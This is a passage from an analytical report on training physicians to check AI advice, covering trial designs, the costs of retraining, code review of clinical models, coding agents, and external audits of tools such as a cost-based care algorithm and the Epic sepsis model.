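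The trial also can't show whether flawed AI advice is worse than none, because nobody worked without AI. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the other Lahore trial, because different physicians took part and the cases in this one may have been easier. Physicians with unaltered GPT-4o advice scored 84.9% in this trial, while those with GPT-4o in the other scored 71.4%. So although physicians given flawed advice here scored 73.3% and those without AI in the other trial scored 42.6%, the difference doesn't establish that flawed advice is better than none.

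*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, also had no untrained group. It found that warning signals beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points. In a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, long clinical experience also gave radiologists only partial protection against automation bias.

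### A trial that would settle the question

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned doctors to AI training or no training and then tested both groups on correct and incorrect advice. Such a trial would not be very hard to run.

The researchers would recruit doctors with no AI training and choose half at random to take the course straight away. The rest would take it after the trial, which would address Qunaibi and colleagues' objection that doctors would lose interest if they did the tests without getting the course. Each doctor would then diagnose some vignettes with correct AI advice, some with wrong advice and some with no AI. The researchers would rotate the vignettes so that each appeared equally often in all three conditions. Graders would not know who had taken the course.

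Two quantities matter for each group:

benefit = score with correct advice − score without AI

harm = score without AI − score with wrong advice

A good course would reduce the harm from wrong AI advice without reducing the benefit from correct advice. Studies should measure both, because a course could reduce the harm just by making doctors suspicious of all AI advice. Suppose untrained doctors score 60% without AI, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice, while trained doctors score 60%, 70% and 50%. The course has halved both the harm and the benefit, from 20 points to 10. With a tool that is wrong in one case out of ten, trained doctors would score 8 points lower on average than untrained ones.

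The trial would have to be larger than those in Lahore, each of which planned for 50 doctors so that it could detect an 8-point gap between two groups. Because the effect of training on harm is a difference between two differences, measuring it with the same precision would take about four times as many doctors, or roughly 200, if each doctor belonged to only one of four groups. Fewer would be needed if each doctor saw every type of advice. A trial of this size is feasible, since 326 doctors finished the 1.5-hour course and both of its tests without pay.

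In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions on their own and then again with an LLM, giving 736 pairs of answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were wrong and the LLM was right, they adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (with a wide confidence interval of 51.0% to 78.4%), so they gave up a correct answer in more than a third of these cases.

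The study also suggests that courses should teach doctors to open an LLM's references and check whether they support its advice. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice more often (77%, up from 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35%, down from 92%). A course that tells doctors to look for references could therefore backfire if they take the presence of a reference as proof. Repeating the test after giving a random half of the physicians a lesson on checking references would come close to the missing trial.

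A study can also easily include a comparison without AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians made treatment decisions for four to six difficult cases, with AI advice on all but one. On the case without advice, they chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. This result matters for judging any course, because doctors who struggle with a case on their own may not recognise wrong advice about it, however well they understand AI. The researchers randomly varied the form of the advice, and they could have varied the training in the same way.

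Outside medicine, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports an experiment that compared 141 people who played the part of an LLM going through training, in an exercise called LLMimic, with 133 who did a control activity. The LLMimic group rated their AI literacy higher afterwards, averaging 55.2 against 51.4 for the control group. These self-ratings don't show whether someone can catch an error, which for a doctor also depends on medical knowledge. The experiment mainly shows that a control group is practical if its members are given another activity.

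The content of the course would matter too. Lectures about the limits of AI are easy to give, but doctors may need practice with outputs that are wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes one possible format, a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then did an exercise with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. A trial could compare a lecture alone with a lecture plus practice, which would help hospitals decide whether the practice justifies the extra time away from patients.

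### How long the effects last

Little is known about whether doctors retain what they learn. In the study of the 1.5-hour course, each doctor had at most two weeks to complete the course and all the tests, with no later follow-up. Qunaibi and colleagues call for research on whether the gains last and recommend refresher courses. The two Lahore trials tested each physician in a single session, so they did not measure how quickly the skills fade.

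The closest evidence comes from clinicians who learned by using a tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, software that checks a clinician's decisions during a visit and shows a red alert when it finds a serious problem. Over time, clinicians with the tool had fewer visits in which the first check produced a red alert. They seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them.

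The improvement was uneven. The clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved lost some of their gains towards the end of the period when the researchers were actively promoting the tool, perhaps because they had lost interest. The others were still getting regular feedback, so their progress does not show what would remain after the tool was switched off, let alone months after a single course. They were also learning to avoid their own mistakes with the AI's help. A doctor who gets good at this will see fewer alerts but may be no better at noticing when one is wrong.

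The lessons may go out of date even if a doctor remembers all of them. The American trial used GPT-4 in 2023, the Lahore trials used GPT-4o, and the later trial of warning signals used ChatGPT-5.1. A lesson about one model's typical mistakes may not apply to its successor, which may make fewer mistakes or more convincing ones. General habits, such as checking for findings that don't fit a diagnosis, should stay useful for longer.

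Sensible habits need testing too. *From Tool to Teammate* found no significant difference in accuracy between doctors who formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's and those who saw the AI's first, although many teachers would recommend forming an opinion first. The order might still matter when the AI's advice is wrong, which that comparison did not isolate. The trial of trained and untrained doctors could examine both problems at little extra cost by retesting the same doctors six months later, on new cases and with whatever model they were using by then.

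## What retraining doctors would cost

The main cost of a course for doctors is usually the time they spend on it. A first round of training costs roughly

cost = doctors × (hours × hourly cost of a doctor's time + course fee) + teaching + assessment.

The fee for an outside course covers the teachers' pay, so teaching is a separate cost only if the hospital runs the course itself. The hospital must pay part of the cost again whenever new doctors join or the tools change so much that the old lessons no longer apply.

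Recertification gives an idea of how these costs divide between fees and doctors' time. American internists who want to stay board-certified have to complete learning modules and exams. *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program* (Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi, 2015) estimated that the 2015 version of this programme would cost $5.7 billion over ten years, made up of $561 million in fees and 32.7 million hours of doctors' time valued at $5.1 billion. The average cost per internist was $23,607, with a 95% confidence interval from $5,380 to $66,383. The estimate is rough because there were no precise data on how long the activities take. Still, fees would be the larger part only if the true time cost were less than about a ninth of the estimate.

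The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* gives median pay of $132.66 an hour, or $275,930 a year, in May 2025. This probably understates the hourly cost of retraining, because the agency's wage figures leave out overtime, employers' spending on benefits, and the self-employed, according to its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The totals from Sandhu and colleagues imply about $156 an hour a decade earlier. Neither figure includes the income a hospital loses when a doctor sees fewer patients. A hospital can avoid these costs by having doctors study in the evening, but then the doctors bear them.

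At the median wage, the time a doctor spends on a 20-hour course is worth $2,653, so the fee would be the larger part of the cost only if it exceeded that amount. A 90-minute introduction takes only $199 worth of time, so its fee could easily be the larger part.

### From an introduction to a fellowship

| Training | Time per doctor | Value of the time at median pay | What it mainly prepares a doctor for |
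|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 1.5 hours | $199 | Knowing that the tools make mistakes |
| AI literacy course | 20 hours | $2,653 | Output review, reading an audit report |
| Programming and model evaluation | 400 hours (assumed) | $53,064 | Helping with a performance audit, reading simple code |
| Clinical informatics fellowship | 2 years | $551,860 | Running and overseeing a hospital's clinical software |

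The first two rows match the online course that Qunaibi and colleagues tested and the training in the Lahore trials. The 400 hours (ten 40-hour weeks) are an assumption for a doctor who has never programmed. Someone who studied statistics or computing before medical school would need less time. The fellowship figure overstates the loss because fellows also do useful work for their hospitals.

*Promoting AI Competencies for Medical Students* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 published programmes that lasted between 16 hours and a year. Three taught basic programming, and only one explicitly taught students to evaluate AI models critically. A hospital could therefore pay for a long course and still have doctors who had never tested a model. McGrath and colleagues describe a three-day course for radiology residents that improved their confidence and self-reported knowledge in the short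 term.

A master's degree falls between the last two rows and adds tuition. For a working doctor, the study time probably costs more than the tuition. If a hypothetical degree cost $50,000 and took 1,000 hours of study, those hours would be worth $132,660 at median pay, more than twice the tuition.

### A hospital with 500 doctors

A 20-hour course for 500 doctors would take 10,000 hours of their time. At 2,000 working hours a year, that equals five years of full-time work by one doctor, worth about $1.3 million at median pay. If all the hours came out of clinics with 20-minute appointments, the hospital would lose 30,000 appointments. But the course would take only 1% of each doctor's working year, so a hospital could manage it by spreading the sessions over several months.

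If each doctor trained for 400 hours, the same hospital would use 200,000 hours, a fifth of its doctors' working time for a year. That equals 100 full-time years and is worth about $26.5 million. No hospital could do this without hiring replacements or closing services. It would also be a strange use of the money, since most of these doctors would never have reason to read a model's code.

Teaching adds little to the cost of the shorter course. In groups of 25, the hospital would need 20 groups and 400 hours of teaching. If each hour of teaching took an hour of preparation, and the teachers earned as much as the doctors, teaching would add about $106,000, or 8%. A recorded course would cost less. The 400-hour course would need smaller groups because programming is harder to teach in large ones. With ten doctors to a group, it would need 20,000 hours of teaching, which is ten teachers working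 full time for a year, not counting preparation.

Finding those teachers may be harder than paying them. One of the programmes that Ma and colleagues reviewed struggled to find people who knew both clinical medicine and medical informatics. McGrath and colleagues argue that junior lecturers need their own training at the same time, which adds to the cost.

Assessment is also fairly cheap if the test is short. For 500 doctors, a 75-minute test like the one in the Lahore trials would take 625 hours, worth about $83,000, plus the graders' time. Courses often skip the test or replace it with a questionnaire. Of the 11 programmes in the review by Ma and colleagues, five measured learning by asking students to rate themselves and only one used an objective test of knowledge. Leaving out the test saves a hospital about 6% of the cost of doctors' time, but the hospital doesn't find out whether the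 course worked.

Refresher training could eventually cost more than the initial teaching and assessment combined. A five-hour refresher every year would take 2,500 hours, worth about $332,000, so after four years the hospital would have spent as much on refreshers as on the original course. How much refresher training doctors need, if any, depends on how quickly the skills fade, which is still unclear.

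### All American doctors

The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025), from the Federation of State Medical Boards, counted 1,082,187 doctors with full, active licences at the end of 2024. Multiplying this by the hours and the median wage gives the value of the time alone, without fees, teachers, assessment or repetition:

| Training for every licensed doctor | Total hours | Full-time years | Value of the time |
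|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 1.6 million | 812 | $215 million |
| 20 hours | 21.6 million | 10,822 | $2.9 billion |
| 400 hours | 433 million | 216,437 | $57.4 billion |

These totals depend on the number of doctors to train, which could be lower. The census includes some licensed doctors who no longer see patients, though it leaves out residents on training licences. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 862,800 jobs for physicians and surgeons in 2025. Using that figure would lower the 20-hour total to $2.3 billion and the 400-hour total to $45.8 billion.

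The full-time years are perhaps more informative than the dollars, because the country is short of doctors. The census cites the Association of American Medical Colleges' projection of a shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Giving everyone a 20-hour course within one year would remove the equivalent of about 10,800 full-time doctors, somewhat less than the low end of that range. Giving everyone the 400-hour course in a year would remove two and a half times the high end. Spread over ten years, the 20-hour course would remove the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time doctors at any one time, which seems bearable.

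New doctors add to the total every year. In 2024, 32,989 doctors received their first full licence, and 20 hours of training for all of them would take up time worth about $88 million. Medical schools and residencies could provide this training as their new AI requirements come into force. The country would have less time to benefit from training doctors near retirement. According to the census, 31% of licensed doctors are 60 or older.

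A cheaper plan would start with specialties that already use AI heavily, such as radiology. Radiologists' median pay is $420,860, so 20 hours of training would take about $4,050 worth of each one's time, compared with $2,350 for a family doctor. But radiologists hold only 28,700 jobs, so the time for all of them would be worth around $116 million. This plan would leave out the general practitioners who use LLMs for summaries and notes.

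Even the 20-hour programme would be expensive for a course whose effect on catching errors is unknown. The 200-doctor trial outlined earlier would use 4,000 hours of course time, worth about $531,000, or less than 0.02% of the cost of training everyone. Running the trial first would be sensible, even if recruitment and testing multiplied its cost several times.

### Training a few doctors deeply

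A hospital could instead give all its doctors a 90-minute introduction and train a handful of them to test tools. For 500 doctors, the introduction would take 750 hours, and training five of them for 400 hours each would take another 2,000. The total of 2,750 hours is worth about $365,000, just over a quarter of the cost of a 20-hour course for everyone.

The two plans pay for different kinds of checking. A 20-hour course is meant to improve output review, which each doctor has to do for her own patients. Five trained colleagues can't do that for her, but they could help with a performance audit, whose results would benefit every doctor and patient who uses the tool. For finding out whether a sepsis score needs a different threshold, five people who can analyse the records are more useful than 500 who have heard a lecture on thresholds.

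The five doctors would also need time to use their training. One day a week each comes to about 2,000 hours a year, as much as the training itself. A hospital that paid for the course and then returned them to full clinical schedules would waste most of its money, and it could lose a good part of the investment if two of them left. Hiring a data scientist or statistician would avoid some of the training, but doctors would still have to judge whether the labels and outcomes made medical sense.

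The United States already has a specialist route of this type in clinical informatics, the medical subspecialty concerned with information systems in patient care. The American Board of Medical Specialties approved the certificate in 2011, and the first doctors received it in 2013 (ABMS, 2025). Only doctors already certified in another specialty can obtain it. The American Medical Informatics Association reports 2,501 certified doctors in *There are 2501 Diplomates Certified in the Medical Subspecialty of Clinical Informatics*. That is about one in 430 licensed doctors.

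On average, then, a group of 500 doctors would include slightly more than one certified informatician, but many hospitals probably have none. *Clinical informatics subspecialists*, an analysis of everyone certified from 2013 to 2019, raises the possibility that these doctors are unevenly distributed geographically. The certificate also covers much more than machine learning, so a certified doctor may know a great deal about record systems but have little experience testing models.

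The supply of doctors certified in clinical informatics is growing slowly. The same analysis counted 2,018 certified by 2019 and found that the number of new certificates a year fell after 2016. Doctors could once qualify through work experience, but AMIA's *Clinical Informatics Subspecialty* reports that this route closed after the 2025 application cycle. New applicants now need a fellowship of at least 24 months, according to the American Board of Preventive Medicine's *Clinical Informatics*.

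Few doctors take such fellowships. AMIA (2026) lists 53 matches for the whole country. Around 1.9% of American doctors have left the licensed workforce each year since 2020. If informaticians leave at the same rate, the field loses about 48 people a year, nearly as many as the match brings in. Informaticians may be younger than other doctors and leave more slowly, and some fellows may find places outside the match. Either way, the number of specialists would not grow quickly.

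Doubling the present number through fellowships would take 2,501 doctors two years each, or 5,002 years of training. At median pay, that time is worth about $1.4 billion, roughly half the cost of the 20-hour course for all doctors. Fellowship programmes would also have to expand a great deal, because at 53 new fellows a year, doubling the total would take about 47 years even if no one left. For most hospitals, a more realistic way to get people who can audit a tool soon is to hire more data scientists and offer shorter training to doctors who already know some statistics.

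### Using the training that doctors already do

The usual reply to these totals is that AI training can fit into courses doctors already take. In the American Medical Association survey, training on the electronic record system was the most popular format, while 46% of respondents wanted to learn on the job and 40% chose online continuing education. About two-thirds chose at least one form of continuing education (live, online or pre-recorded).

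According to ABMS, 796,162 doctors were taking part in continuing certification on 30 June 2026, or 78% of those with an active certificate from one of its member boards. The boards could reach most of these doctors by adding AI to activities the doctors already have to complete, with little extra spending on administration.

The saving in doctors' time is less certain, because it depends on what the new material replaces. Sandhu and colleagues found that the cost of recertification was sensitive to how much credit doctors could get for continuing education they were already doing. If an AI module replaces another of the same length, doctors spend no extra time but miss what the other module would have taught them. If the board adds the AI module without removing anything, doctors' time costs as much as before.

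The recertification figures also suggest how much AI training would fit into recertification. They work out to about 135 hours per internist over ten years, or 13 to 14 a year. Two hours of AI training a year would take up around 15% of this time and add up to 20 hours over the decade. A single 20-hour course would use all the recertification time for almost a year and a half, and a 400-hour course would use it for almost 30 years.

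Doctors may resist if a board adds hours without removing any. The internal medicine board increased its requirements and fees in 2014. After mounting criticism, it suspended some of the content requirements in February 2015 but kept the higher fees. The Hospitalist's *Maintaining Board Certification Has High Hidden Cost* (2015) reports that Dhruv Kazi, one of the researchers behind the cost estimate, compared the time for recertification to the whole clinical workload of 1,785 physicians over ten years. A 20-hour AI course for every licensed doctor would take about two-thirds as many hours as recertification does over that period.

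One advantage of record-system training is that it can cover the exact tool doctors use. A half-hour lesson on a sepsis alert could teach the hospital's own threshold, the share of its alerts that are correct, and the kinds of patients the tool tends to miss. Training 500 doctors would take 250 hours of their time, worth about $33,000. To get the figures for the lesson, someone would first have to audit the tool by validating it locally.

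## What reviewing the code involves and how long it takes

A code review requires the program behind the tool, while a local validation needs only the tool's outputs and the patients' records. The reviewer gets a copy of the repository, where developers keep the program's files and their history, and works out how the developers got from hospital records to a finished model. She then compares that model with the one the hospital runs.

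### Getting hold of the code

Many reviews would be impossible because the developer keeps the code private. In 2020, researchers at Google Health reported in *Nature* that their AI system for breast cancer screening outperformed radiologists in some settings. They did not release the training code, which they said had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They also said that their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work.

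Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, disagreed. They searched the description of the system's three networks for six basic training settings per network, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Of the 16 values that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. They also rejected the technical excuse for withholding the code, arguing that Google could have published it even if nobody else could run it, perhaps with a few artificial cases to show how it processes new data. Publishing the code would have made part of a code review possible, since a reader can check the inputs and the label without running anything.

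In *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) argued that releasing data widely changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients. They wrote that this is why large sets of breast images with known cancer outcomes are rarely open to everyone. That is a good reason to protect the scans, but training code need not contain any patient's data. The weights are riskier to release because someone might be able to extract information about the training patients from them. Haibe-Kains and colleagues point to techniques that limit this risk. If a dataset has to stay private, they would at least let a few highly trained, independent investigators check the analysis.

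Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to keep their code secret, since publishing it helps competitors. An outside reviewer could read it in confidence, which would avoid this problem, but doctors would then have to trust the reviewer.

Developers still differ in whether they publish their code. The maker of the Epic sepsis model did not. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) built several medical imaging models and published their code, but withheld three hospital datasets for privacy reasons. It is unclear how many hospital tools come with readable code. A manufacturer can give clinicians the information the FDA wants them to have without publishing any code.

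### From hospital records to the running tool

After obtaining the repository, the reviewer first has to rebuild the environment by installing the exact versions of the programming language and other software that the program depends on. With different versions, the program may crash or, worse, run but give slightly different numbers. Rebuilding may take minutes if the developers recorded or packaged the versions they used with a tool such as Conda or Docker, but otherwise it can take days of trial and error.

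Next she traces how the program selects and labels patients. She follows the records from the raw files to the final training table and counts the patients at each stage. Suppose the program drops everyone without a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model then learns only from patients somebody was already worried about, although the hospital may use it on everyone. The line that drops those patients is valid code, so noticing the problem takes clinical knowledge, and a doctor can contribute most at this step.

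She then checks whether the answer has leaked into the inputs. For each input, she asks when it entered the record and whether staff suspected the diagnosis by then. A reviewer would catch the antibiotics in the first Epic model this way. Leakage in images is harder to find. Zhao and colleagues describe a model for detecting a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often insert a chest drain after they diagnose the condition, so a model can score well by recognising the drain. It will then tend to miss untreated patients, for whom the tool would be most useful. The code contains no reference to drains, and the main training dataset did not record which images showed one. A clinician who knew when patients get drains raised the concern.

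The split between training and test data is easier to check, but an error can be as small as one word of code. The program should put all of a patient's scans in the same set. If it splits a list of scans instead of a list of patients, the model is tested partly on patients whose scans it was trained on. Suppose each patient has four scans and the program randomly assigns 80% of scans to training. For any scan in the test set, the chance that the patient's other three scans are also in the test set is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so more than 99% of the test scans would come from patients in the training data.

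Zhao and colleagues split their data by patient wherever the dataset identified patients, and by individual sample where it did not. A reviewer would want to know which datasets were split by sample. They also used the test data only after they had finished tuning. A developer who instead tries 30 versions on the test data and keeps the one with the best result is partly selecting for luck. A repository may show only the final version, so a reader can't always tell how many times somebody looked at the test results.

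The reviewer can now try to reproduce the reported result. Training often involves chance, for example when the program randomly alters images to make the model less sensitive to small differences, so two correct runs will not match exactly. She has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. The computing may not take long. Zhao and colleagues limited each training run to 30 minutes on two graphics processors, so 30 runs took no more than about 15 hours. Access to the data is the bigger obstacle. An outsider could not repeat the tests on patients from the Aachen and Nagoya hospitals without their private X-rays. When developers cannot share data, Haibe-Kains and colleagues want them to release the model's predictions and the correct labels, which at least lets others redo the statistics.

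Last, she inspects the deployed version. The hospital's model weights, alert threshold and connection to the record system may each differ from those in the repository. The simplest check is to run the same patients' data through both versions and compare the scores. If the scores differ, the cause might be a laboratory value that arrives in different units or a field that is empty for the first few hours of a stay.

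### Hours of reading

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines of code in one sitting, because reviewers found far fewer defects per line when given more than 200. For hourly speed, an unsigned summary on Cacher, a code-sharing site, recommends fewer than 300 lines, describes rates under 500 as still good, and advises stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The summary is weak evidence because it is unsigned, but 200 to 400 lines an hour seems a fair assumption for careful reading.

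At that pace, reviewing a repository of 20,000 lines takes 50 to 100 hours. A doctor who spends 35 hours a week on patient care would spend that much time with patients in 1.4 to 2.9 weeks. If she reviewed no more than 400 lines a sitting, she would need at least 50 sittings, or ten weeks at one every working day.

The sizes in this table are illustrations, since repositories vary enormously.

| What the reviewer reads | Lines (assumed) | Hours at 200–400 lines an hour | Weeks of patient care, at 35 hours each |
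|---|---|---|---|
| Only the parts that select patients, labels and inputs | 2,000 | 5–10 | 0.1–0.3 |
| A major update | 4,000 | 10–20 | 0.3–0.6 |
| The whole repository | 20,000 | 50–100 | 1.4–2.9 |
| A larger repository | 100,000 | 250–500 | 7.1–14.3 |

These hours cover only reading the code. Rebuilding the environment and reproducing the result would take additional time. They are also estimates for someone who programs for a living, which very few doctors do.

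An experienced reviewer would probably read only the parts that define the patients, labels, inputs and data split, so the first row of the table is a better estimate of how long she would take. But finding those 2,000 lines in an unfamiliar program takes practice, and she would miss a faulty unit conversion elsewhere in the code.

She would also have to work out which defects could affect a patient. AgileConnection gives a rough rule of 20 to 30 defects per 1,000 lines of mature code, though this varies with the language and the type of project. At that rate, 20,000 lines would contain 400 to 600 defects, most of which would presumably never affect a patient.

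The reviewer has to reread some of the code after every major update. If an update changes a fifth of the 20,000 lines, the new reading takes 10 to 20 hours, plus the time needed to check how the changes affect the rest. An update such as refitting a model to a hospital's own records can change every weight without changing any code, so the reviewer has nothing new to read.

At the median wage, 50 to 100 hours of a doctor's time is worth about $6,600 to $13,300. This is affordable if one specialist reviews the tool on behalf of every hospital that uses the same version.

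### An algorithm that predicted cost

Some faults become clear only when someone compares a model's outputs with patients' actual outcomes. In a well-known American case, a serious fault was visible to anyone who could read the code but was easy to miss.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial risk score that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. Health systems used this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

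A programmer would probably approve this code. The label is a precise number that insurers already record. All the inputs come from the year before the outcome, so there is no leakage. Race is not among the inputs, which could reassure a reviewer looking for racial bias.

The algorithm's label, cost, was public knowledge. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, on how well they predicted cost. Readers who knew that equally sick patients do not receive equal care would be the most likely to object. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the American health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs. A doctor could know this without being able to program, and one sentence in the documentation would be enough to alert her. She still couldn't tell how much harm the label did, because sicker patients usually do cost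 more and cost might therefore have been a tolerable substitute for illness.

Measuring the harm required comparing the algorithm's risk scores with patients' actual health, which Obermeyer and colleagues did for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so the algorithm rated them as needing less help. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

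The result depended on which outcome the researchers compared with the scores. The algorithm looked fair when they used actual costs, which at the median score were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who accepted the manufacturer's label as the correct answer would have passed the tool.

Doctors had a chance to correct the bias, because the program referred everyone who scored above the 55th percentile to a primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. Other things also affected enrolment, such as where a patient received care, but the doctors' review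 of the algorithm's output seems to have removed little of the bias. This is not surprising, because the bias was a pattern across thousands of patients and each doctor saw only her own.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. Excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients who had the same scores, fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. Changing the label may take only a few lines of code, but it was outcome data that showed the label needed changing and that the change worked.

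### Coding agents

Doctors may no longer have to read code themselves. Coding agents, which are LLMs that can write, run and correct programs from plain-language instructions, can also explain a program to someone who has never written one. An agent could rebuild the environment, list every input and describe the label in plain English. If it did this reliably, doctors would need little programming skill and would spend many fewer hours reading.

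Zhao and colleagues gave clinicians an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A clinician describes the model she wants, and the agent turns this into a written specification for her to check. The agent then writes the code and tries up to 30 rounds of changes, keeping a change only if the model does better on a measure fixed at the start. Across 12 imaging tasks, clinicians typically waited less than 20 minutes for a first working version, although tuning took longer. For the model that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles, tuning raised sensitivity from 60% to 91% at a fixed rate of false alarms.

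Since the training images had no labels for chest drains, the agent proposed building a second model to detect them, and the clinician agreed. The agent then trained the pneumothorax model to depend less on drains, and the share of false alarms attributable to a drain fell from 40% to 19%. On X-rays without drains, the new model did better than the original at every hospital or dataset where the researchers tested it. In another task, the agent pointed out that a clinician had asked for a model to outline the pelvic bones, but the available labels covered only the tops of the thigh bones.

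Still, the clinician had to know about the drains, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even experienced clinicians can miss such shortcuts. The agent improves performance on whatever measure it starts with. If a hospital asked it to find the patients with the greatest needs but chose cost as the measure, the agent could spend all 30 rounds getting better at predicting cost.

The agent's own explanations need checking too. In its user guidance for the pneumothorax model, the agent wrote that the default sensitivity is about 60% and that this setting favours specificity (fewer false alarms) because "a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false positive". This reasoning is backwards, because if missed cases are more harmful, the threshold should favour sensitivity. A doctor can spot this mistake because the guidance is in English and concerns medicine, but she would be much less likely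 to spot an equally muddled line of Python.

All six clinicians who tried the system found communication with the agent efficient, but three said that models built this way need extensive external testing. The researchers didn't compare the clinicians' models with those of an ordinary development team.

Radiologists at Case Western Reserve University have reached a similar position with simpler tools. In Carey's *Imaging fellow tries vibe coding to solve radiology challenges*, Kaustav Bera describes five programs his group made with Claude Code and ChatGPT Codex, including a dashboard for the safety of contrast agents and a tool for calculating diagnostic accuracy. The group published them in April 2026 as examples and warned that nobody had checked them thoroughly for errors. A mistake in the accuracy calculator could make a bad model look good. Bera wants such tools to be used in research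 but not in diagnosis.

The best evidence on how code review changes when AI agents write most of the code comes from outside medicine. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of changes, and the total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

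| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company kept up mostly by having AI review changes too. After the company set its goal, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable changes to get from the first human review to approval, though they may have been more complex in ways the researchers could not measure.

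The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is evidence that the agents did not lower quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. It would be particularly weak in medicine, because developers undo a change when they notice that something has gone wrong. The care-management algorithm ran exactly as its makers intended, so they would have seen no reason to undo anything.

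The results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI, and its code was not medical. Using an agent to help review one manufacturer's tool also doesn't create more code to review. A hospital whose doctors build their own tools would be more like the company, with far more code and no more people to check it. The company's reviewers were professional developers, and they still approved half the changes without comment. Doctors who cannot read the code would find it even harder to do more than approve it.

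Agents reduce the work of reading code but add some work in checking the agent. A doctor could make this checking easier by asking for results that she can verify with her medical knowledge. For example, the agent could list the inputs with the time each one enters the record, or pick 20 patients at random and show their labels beside their notes so that she can judge whether the labels are right. A colleague who programs could also test the agent's reliability by planting a few known faults, such as ten patients who appear in both the training and the test data, and seeing how many the agent finds. None of this is possible if the manufacturer will not share the code.

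## Testing an algorithm without reading its code

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "black box audit" for a test that relies only on a tool's outputs. In a white box audit, the auditor also has the code and weights, but manufacturers rarely allow this access. Liu and colleagues think running the tool on new cases gives most of the benefit of a white box audit.

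### The Epic sepsis model

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covers 27,697 patients across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The researchers took the scores the tool had already produced, used the records to identify which patients had developed sepsis, and gave the tool no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. They used the alert threshold that the hospital had chosen from Epic's suggested range, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

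Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the tool missed 1,709 of them, for a sensitivity of 33%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a notice from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), researcher Karandeep Singh attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that measure by detecting what clinicians already suspect. Singh calls the definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he does not call Epic's analysis wrong. The tool missed two-thirds of Michigan's sepsis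 cases, which reading its code would not have revealed.

The tool's performance varied between hospitals, so Michigan's result did not show how well it worked elsewhere. Tuttle and colleagues cite outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a later study, by researchers at three universities, in which the tool did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

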